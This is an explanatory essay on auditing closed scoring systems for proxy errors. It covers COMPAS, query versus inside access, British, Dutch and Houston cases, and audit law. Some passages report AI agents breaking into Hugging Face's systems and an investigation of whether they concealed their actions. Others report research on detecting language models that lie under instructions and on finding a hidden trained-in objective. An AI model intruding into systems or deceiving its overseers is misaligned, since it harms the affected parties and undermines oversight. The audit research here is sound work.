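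When Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from the scores, they found that COMPAS doesn't necessarily depend on race. They say ProPublica wrongly assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three age bands instead, but the criticism may still hold in a weaker form because the bands are wide. On their curve, a 25-year-old scores 0.82 higher than an otherwise identical 45-year-old, and both could fall into the middle band. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average than the others, some of the effect of age would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

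The reconstruction also has a weak point, because it assumes that at most ages somebody in the data had the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues couldn't check this for the work and education subscale. If very few young defendants had a steady job and a finished education, even the lowest scores among the young would include points for that subscale. The line could then bend even if the formula uses age exactly as documented. Rudin and colleagues accept that only the designers of COMPAS can verify their hypotheses.

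Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether the low scores were mistakes. Outsiders and equivant, the company behind the model, even disagree about its inputs. Rudin and colleagues describe a model based on 137 variables, while equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to another study, says that most of the 137 concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

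Query-only access would have settled several of these points. An auditor could have submitted the same imaginary defendant at every age from 18 to 70 and seen whether the score fell in a straight line. The auditor could then have varied the answers about work and education. These queries would not have shown whether re-arrest is a good proxy for crime.

### A minimum, or not enough?

Researchers disagree about how much an audit can achieve with queries alone. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least query access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's structure without its weights. Auditors can use queries to test the model that people will actually face, but none of the alternatives determines what that model does, because developers can produce many different models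 from the same data or structure.

Cen and Alur see four further advantages. The owner reveals little about how the model works. The auditor can test cases that haven't arisen yet, even before the model goes into use. The same audit works for different kinds of model, so the auditor needn't redesign it when a developer changes the architecture. And a model can answer thousands of queries with little effort, while testing a human hiring panel would take up a lot of people's time.

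*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of auditing a system only through queries. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor must guess which ones matter, and those guesses bias the results. Rare failures can escape any reasonable set of tests. The auditor also can't study the system's parts separately, for example to see whether a language model avoids a harmful answer by itself or only because a filter blocks it. With inside access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, examine the model's internal workings, and retrain it slightly to see whether it has abilities that ordinary queries don't reveal.

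The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that query access is sometimes insufficient, since it can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful. Their case for access beyond queries is strongest for rare failures, which matter a great deal in a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon. It is weaker for the average gap in a lender's approvals, which rare cases hardly change.

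For proxy errors, the most important part of Casper and colleagues' argument is about "outside-the-box" access, roughly access to development records. In their comparison of auditing techniques, only this access, and not full access to the weights, lets an auditor evaluate the developer's methods and data. Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind its news feed weighted an emotional reaction five times as heavily as a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. An auditor querying the feed might have noticed more angry posts, but one who could see the objective would have learned that Facebook was rewarding them.

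Whether a model passes an audit depends on the legal presumption as well as the measured gap. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis represents that presumption. They note that New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring tools require statistically significant data but don't specify the test. Suppose an auditor runs 200 queries per group and finds selection rates of 50% and 44%, a gap of 6 points with a margin of error of almost 10 points. The tool passes if the city presumes it is fair, because the auditor can't rule out a gap of zero, but it fails if the city presumes a gap of at least 5 points until the employer shows otherwise.

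### What more access adds in simulated audits

Some investigators can't even query the model they are investigating. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

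The paper, dated November 2026, measures how much different kinds of access help. Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, called a probe, in place of a human auditor and trained it on examples with known answers. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe, and how much access it had to the model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer, and then the hidden layers, which hold a neural network's intermediate calculations.

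In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers with artificial data and known gaps. More access to the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, or 1 to 3 percentage points. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it. An audit with 100 queries is still small, since the subtraction at the start of this section would have a margin of error of about 20 points with 50 queries per group. An auditor with thousands of queries would probably gain even less from inside access.

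In the second task, the probe had to classify a reported answer as the model's real answer to the query or a false one. Goyal and colleagues measured its success by AUROC, which the sepsis studies call AUC. Here it is the chance that the probe scores a false answer as more suspicious than a real one. A value of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

With only yes-or-no answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. A "yes" alone contains nothing specific to one application, so the probe would have to learn the whole model to know that the answer should have been "no". On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. With full access, the average AUROC was therefore about 0.69, which means the probe still misranked nearly one pair in three.

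The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. Goyal and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if the model had such instructions and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

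Giving the probes the hidden layer closest to the output raised their AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 from 100 transcripts, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached from 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layer. Access to hidden layers helped more with some models than with others. From the text alone, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma.

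Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on other kinds of lie, such as a model claiming not to know an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind of lie it was close to 0.50. Training on more transcripts usually slightly worsened the results on new kinds of lie.

The practical difference is larger than it looks from these numbers. If suspicion scores follow normal curves with the same spread for lies and honest replies, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest replies will catch 83% of lies if its AUROC is 0.99, but only about 4% if its AUROC is 0.67.

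The drop looks like a proxy error in the detector. It was trained to recognize wrong answers given under instructions to deceive, but it was meant to detect lying in general. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned signs of the instructions, which would be absent from lies that arise in other ways. Testing on more transcripts of the original kind would not have revealed this.

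These simulations are only a rough guide to real audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and the probe for estimating gaps had trained on 1,155 other models whose gaps the researchers knew, which few auditors have. Many of the charts also show the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, which overstates how well the probes perform. But a better method might learn more from the same access.

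None of the three tasks involved checking whether a label matched its target, and the researchers didn't test access to training data or documentation. The finding that more queries can sometimes replace inside access therefore doesn't extend to label bias. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier, more relevant exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

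### When an auditor's answers may not be the real ones

The results of a query audit are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor receives the same answers as everyone else. Cen and Alur write that this match is guaranteed, but an owner who knows about an audit may answer the auditor differently from the public. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators usually have to announce audits in advance.

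Such differences have occurred in practice, though not all were deliberate. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the company changed its algorithm without notice. They also cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and removed the advertisements those searches found, instead of filtering out scams systematically.

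Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study how an auditor can use prior knowledge of the right answers. This knowledge gives no protection if the owner knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible, because the owner can then give answers that look both fair and plausible. A public dataset is therefore useless for catching a dishonest owner, who can see it too.

Private data can help an auditor, who collects cases with known outcomes, keeps them secret, and becomes suspicious if the model's answers are less accurate on them than an honest model's would be. How well this works depends on how far the nearest fair-looking answers are from the known outcomes. If the outcomes are already equal between the groups, fair-looking answers fit them well and the auditor detects nothing. The auditor detects every attempt to deceive if even the nearest fair-looking answers are at the limit of the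 error the auditor tolerates. These results assume that the auditor tolerates enough error for an honest model to pass.

If the auditor's private outcomes have the same label bias as the model, the method may catch a dishonest owner but will not detect the proxy error. An honest developer who had replaced cost with need as the model's target could even look dishonest to an auditor who checked the answers against cost.

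Godinot and colleagues calculate how few false answers it takes to mislead an auditor who has no such data. To hide an excess gap of g in an audit whose smaller group has n people, an owner must change at least g × n answers. With 200 people in each group, two false answers are enough to hide one percentage point, and 20 are enough to hide ten. If the auditor already knows the correct answers to k of the queries, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

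1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k

where m is the number of false answers, N is the total number of queries, and q is the chance that the owner fails to recognise a check query. With q at 0.8 and 50 check queries, an auditor would detect a hidden gap of ten points 87% of the time, but a hidden gap of one point only 18% of the time. With five check queries, the chance of detecting ten points is also 18%.

Their remedy is to hide which cases the auditor is examining. The owner must commit to answers for a much larger set of cases, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve some of them without revealing which. To be confident of passing, the owner must then falsify answers across the whole set. In their calculations for three real datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because their theorem shows how many false answers are enough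 to pass reliably, but doesn't prove that an owner would fail with fewer. The method also helps little when one group is very small. In a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 check queries.

An owner may also answer every query truthfully and then put a different model into use. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how large a gap the auditor can't rule out if the new model has to agree with the old one only on the audited cases. The gap can grow by at least

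(M − B)/s

where B is the number of audited cases, s is the size of the larger group, and M is the number of cases in which a changed answer would widen the gap. Take a population of 20,000, with 10,000 people in each group, and a model that approves half of each. M is then 10,000. After an audit of 1,540 cases, which is 770 per group, the formula gives 0.85, so the new model could have a gap of 85 points. To bring this down to 5 points, the auditor would have to test 9,500 cases.

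This is a worst case, because it assumes a model flexible enough to give any pattern of answers. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary logistic regressions and neural networks, the gaps were smaller than the formula's maximum, and larger audits reduced them but did not remove them. Their calculation also covers only a single audit. An auditor who keeps drawing new random cases from the decisions people receive is measuring the model in use, so the sample sizes at the start of this section apply again.

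Broward County had recorded the scores in ProPublica's data for its own use before the reporters asked for them, so nobody had produced them for an audit. The disadvantage was that the reporters could not choose which cases they saw. An auditor who has recorded answers and can also query the model can resubmit some past cases and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. If they differ, either the owner has changed the model or some of the answers are false.

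## How proxy errors in closed systems were found and corrected

Correcting a gap between a label and its target takes more than finding it. Somebody first has to suspect an error and get access to enough of the system to look for it. They then have to diagnose it by working out what the model measures instead of the target. A challenge in court, in the press or in private then gives the owner a reason to act. The owner repairs the model or stops using it, and someone re-checks the result on new data.

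The researchers who studied the American health-cost algorithm were able to make a first repair because a hospital shared its records and the manufacturer cooperated. In the other cases, at least one step went wrong.

| Case | What worked | What stalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher ratings in Houston | Suspicion and a challenge in court | Access, and so diagnosis |
| A British model that looks for benefit fraud | Suspicion, and access to some test results | Diagnosis of the label, and outside re-checking |
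| A welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam | Access to the model and its training data | Outside diagnosis came after the city had stopped using the model |
| A welfare model in Amsterdam | Access, and re-checking in a pilot | Repair |

### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved. The target was a teacher's effectiveness, and the proxy was growth on standardised tests. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the method in outline. SAS compared the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course, and divided the result by its standard error:

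Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

An index of 2 or more meant a rating of "well above", and an index under −2 meant "well below". An index from −1 up to 1 meant no detectable difference.

Dividing by the standard error makes the index reflect both the size of the shortfall and how certain it is. Suppose the pupils of two teachers both fall 2.2 points short of average growth. If the standard error is 2 for a teacher with 25 pupils, it will be roughly 1 for a teacher with 100. The first teacher gets an index of −1.1 and the second gets −2.2, so only the second is "well below", although their pupils did equally badly.

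In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The share of those teachers who left rose from 20.3% in 2011–12 to 25.0% in 2013–14, far below the 85% the goal required. The district said it dismissed nobody on the scores alone, but the court thought the records indicated otherwise.

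The teachers' union and nine teachers had good reason to distrust the scores, and they sued. SAS treated its source code and the details of its method as trade secrets and refused to show them even to the district. The district did not check the scores or hire anyone to do so. Teachers got a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's teaching that counted as theirs. The union's expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could but still failed to reproduce the scores.

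A teacher who found a mistake couldn't get it corrected promptly either. The district said that changing one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might alter everyone else's scores. A teacher would therefore need the data behind all the scores to verify one.

### What the Houston court decided

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas distinguished between whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, by its own rules and with the right data, and whether a correctly calculated score measured effectiveness.

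The teachers won the right to go to trial on the first question. The American Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process, and many of the teachers had a property interest in their jobs. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested, and an appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The Houston teachers were in a similar position. The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

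The teachers lost on the second question, which concerned the proxy. The law required only a rational connection between the scores and the aim of employing effective teachers, and even an imprecise measure can meet that standard. The teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, if that means a teacher's effect on growth in test results. This concession is weaker than it sounds, because it defines the target as something very close to the label. A critic of the scores would want to know how well test growth represents good teaching.

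The two sides had settled without a trial by 10 October 2017 (Ravitch (2017)). According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, the district agreed to give up the method. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

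The teachers got the score removed without anyone working out what, if anything, was wrong with it. One of them, Daniel Santos, had won awards but was rated ineffective. That is a good reason to suspect the score, but awards are also a proxy for good teaching, and the lawsuit did not establish which of the two was inaccurate in his case.

The teachers also alleged that the district had a policy of making supervisors bring their ratings of classroom practice into line with the EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. If the teachers were right, the district was spoiling the best independent measure it had. An auditor who later compared the ratings with the scores would have found that they agreed, and might have taken the agreement as proof that the scores were sound.

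### How far a trade-secret claim protects a score

Trade secrecy has protected other scores, though it did not save Houston's policy. The Houston judge mentions State v. Loomis, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a COMPAS score. Omar's *Unabashed Bias* quotes that court's acknowledgement that the developer had cited its proprietary interest to avoid disclosing how the score weighs its factors. The COMPAS score was not supposed to determine the sentence, whereas Houston's policies made it very hard for a hearing officer to disregard a teacher's score. An owner who calls a score "one factor among several" is therefore in a stronger legal position, even if the people using the score rarely go against it.

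The Houston argument also works only against government bodies. An applicant rejected by a private helpline has no constitutional right to due process from the company.

Secrecy can also leave nobody responsible for diagnosing errors. Omar reports that the maker of the health-cost algorithm defended it as highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", and said health systems and doctors could address any gaps in care. But the maker had promoted the algorithm in its brochure as a way to find patients who needed help before their health became catastrophic. Customers were poorly placed to find the gaps because the maker didn't tell them how the model combined its inputs. Still, two New York state regulators challenged the company in a letter on the day the study appeared.

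### How the British disparities became public

People who claim Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to estimate how likely each request is to be fraudulent, and staff review the requests it rates as high risk.

According to Coston, the label was any inaccuracy in a claim, but DWP wrote in a redacted impact assessment that it trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged to be fraud or not. The department's own document is the better evidence for this model, although Coston's description may fit another version or another system. An investigator's judgment is a closer measure of fraud than an inaccuracy is, but it is still a proxy, because investigators can mistake confusion for dishonesty and can judge only the claims that reach them.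 The assessment lists the risk that the historical data contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes".

The department knew about the model's disparities before the public did. Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the report gave the reassuring conclusion of a fairness analysis but not its results. The charity then obtained an 11-page analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred to staff and in what happened after referral. Redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse.

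DWP disclosed more under pressure from Parliament. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the Public Accounts Committee criticised the department for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and that the department then committed to publishing its analysis of bias. DWP published the figures for 2024–25 in July 2025, in a fairness assessment titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

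| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was "correct" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

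(For people aged 66 and over, the first ratio was 49.24, but they made up only 0.1% of the cases.)

### Reading the department's figures

The department counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refuses the advance. It calls the result for a group good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, and says the result needs further attention if one is above and the other below. By this standard, the model works well for couples and people who reported an illness, and less well for older people and non-UK nationals.

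The standard is too lenient. Let p be the share of referred single claimants whom staff refuse. Among all requests scored, the share that the model refers and staff then approve is higher or lower for couples than for single claimants by a factor of

0.83 × (1 − 0.24p)/(1 − p)

If p is 30%, the factor is 1.10, so couples face more mistaken referrals than single people even though the model refers them less often. The factor exceeds 1 when p is above about 21%, but outsiders can't tell whether p is that high because the tables contain only ratios. For people aged 55 to 65, the same calculation gives a factor of at least 2.8 whatever p is, and for non-UK nationals it gives at least 2.27 if the ratio of 0.97 is accurate.

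The nationality result resembles the COMPAS dispute. Referrals were about equally reliable for UK and non-UK nationals, yet far more non-UK nationals went through a review that ended in approval. The department says the harm is small, citing a median delay of one day for advances that the model referred and staff approved, though a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

The column of "correct" referrals may contain the same errors as the label, because the model learned from officials' past judgments and the department now checks it against officials' new judgments. An honest claimant who can't produce a document in time could count as a fraudster in both. Staff also receive control cases and don't know which requests the model has referred. This sensible precaution prevents the score from influencing their decisions, but it can't reveal a mistake they would make anyway.

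Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test, because too few of the referred claimants had answered its equality questions. Even the department can't tell from this analysis whether the model treats people differently by race.

DWP concluded that concerns of discrimination were minimal, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. Retraining may help if fraud has changed since the model was last trained, but it won't remove label bias if the new labels come from the same kind of decision.

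### What information requests could and could not obtain

DWP's official transparency record for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), gives outsiders little to re-check. It describes the label only as "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds the architecture, the datasets and almost everything about the development data. DWP cites section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets a public body refuse a request if disclosure would harm law enforcement. This is the gaming argument again, and it is a weak reason to withhold the label definition, because a fraudster gains little from learning who decided that past claims were fraudulent.

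Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 requests to the department about its automated fraud detection, all made through one public website. The department fully answered 7 and partly answered 24. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the information regulator, and it did not give those documents to people who had asked for the same information without complaining. Access therefore depended on persistence and legal knowledge as well as what the law allowed.

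Access to information about the model may also be getting worse. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, and that it now withholds some kinds of information it once disclosed. The group isn't neutral, since it wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained bias, but Currie and Spring's counts support its complaint about access.

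### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a welfare model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED got much more access than the British campaigners did. They obtained the model itself and the data behind it, which covered 12,707 past investigations, and published their findings in 2023.

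Because the reporters had the model, they could test it directly, which nobody could do in Houston. They ran it on profiles they created, changing one characteristic at a time to see how it affected the score. They found that being a woman, having children, being young or speaking poor Dutch could move a person up the list. They could also see all 315 inputs, which included caseworkers' subjective comments about, for example, a person's appearance. With the training data, they could then examine whether the city had enough reliable evidence about each group to justify these effects.

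Even with this access, the reporters could show that the model treated similar people differently, but not how much fraud each group committed, because records of past investigations contain no outcomes for people the city never investigated. Their diagnosis also came after Rotterdam had suspended the model in 2021, following criticism from the city's own audit office.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes from the beginning. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications for closer review. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients. It used only 15 inputs, left out obvious ones such as nationality and gender, and chose a type of model that people can read. It also gave reporters access, and MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in June 2025.

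In early tests, Amsterdam's model was more likely to wrongly flag people with a migrant background. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap on past cases. The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months in 2023. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applications than the city had hoped, and was arguably no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November.

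Openness helped the city find the failure during a short pilot, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years. But openness could not make the label better. Smart Check learned from records of past investigations, which show what caseworkers noticed about the people they had chosen to examine. Reweighting these records can even out the errors between groups, but it doesn't make the label more accurate. Still, the pilot doesn't prove that the label caused the failure, because the training set had only a few thousand investigations and the new applicants may have differed from the old ones.

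### An investigation on the company's terms

Houston's teachers had to sue for information, but a system's owner can also invite outsiders to investigate. OpenAI did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

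They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, in order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour (OpenAI asked for this one)

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. The first exclusion matters most for a proxy error, because an investigator has to look at the training to find out whether developers rewarded the wrong thing.

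The visit was planned for two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and provided a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 records, which OpenAI said were unredacted, and could interview its researchers. They could request data but not fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the main model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

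OpenAI had the right to redact the published report and allowed no more than thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. In return, the investigators could describe these terms and state whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said the redactions had not, except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to analyse the records with another OpenAI model, which had taken part in the attack.

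These terms were generous in some ways, since few auditors see so many internal records. But they were also voluntary, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that while negotiating the wording, they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything, but readers have to take their word for this because the evidence stayed with OpenAI.

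### What the law lets outsiders see

No general law required OpenAI to allow outside scrutiny. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. The law did not require the breach to be reported.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Under the text adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation. If the documentation isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. Its powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026. The documentation must state what the model is designed to optimise for,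 which is the closest thing such a model has to a label. The Act does not require the Commission to judge whether that objective is a good proxy for what users want. The public gets only a summary of the training content, and these provisions don't cover narrow scoring models like Houston's or DWP's.

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring, requires more public disclosure but gives the auditor less information. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 44% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.88. For tools that give a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that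 scores above the median.

The calculation uses the tool's results and the candidates' sex, race and ethnicity, but doesn't require the label definition or any record of job performance. The helpline's model could pass with perfect ratios while marking down every former bank clerk, because the law doesn't cover former bank clerks as a group. Even for groups the law covers, equal selection rates don't show that the tool selects the right people within each group. Candidates must receive notice of the tool and can ask what type of data it collects, but this won't reveal what the tool was trained to predict.

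People who investigate a closed system without its owner's help face legal risks in the United States. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* describes several methods, such as collecting results from volunteers, gathering public data automatically and testing how a system treats fake accounts. Fake accounts are useful because the investigator controls every characteristic of each one. But a company may argue that such work breaks its terms of service, infringes copyright or violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. An investigator who would probably win in court may still be unable to afford the case, so Consumer Reports proposes legal protection for good-faith research.

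### Cases that nobody found

This section covers only proxy errors that were discovered, so it is a poor guide to how common such errors are. Suppose 20 out of 100 open models have a serious proxy error, and outsiders find half of these. Suppose also that 40 out of 100 closed models have one, and outsiders find a tenth of these. The public would then know of 10 faulty open models and 4 faulty closed ones. Judging by the known cases, open models would seem worse, although closed models are faulty twice as often.

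The known cases also come disproportionately from public bodies. Houston's school district, DWP and the two Dutch cities all answer to voters, and in some of these cases outsiders could use constitutional claims or information laws that don't apply to a private lender. Computer Weekly mentions similar investigations of welfare systems in Denmark and Sweden. Welfare models may be unusually bad, or only unusually easy to investigate. Large errors are over-represented too, because a union or newsroom is more likely to notice them and think them worth the expense of investigating.

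A model may attract no complaints because it is sound, or because the people it misjudges do not know that it exists.

To estimate how common proxy errors are, an auditor would have to draw models at random from a complete list and examine each one drawn, whether or not anyone had complained about it. A fairly small sample would be informative. If an auditor examined 60 models and found no serious proxy error, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of all the models on the list had one, provided that the audit would have caught any such error in the sample. Catching these errors requires access to the label definitions and to an independent measure of the target, which none of the laws described above guarantees.
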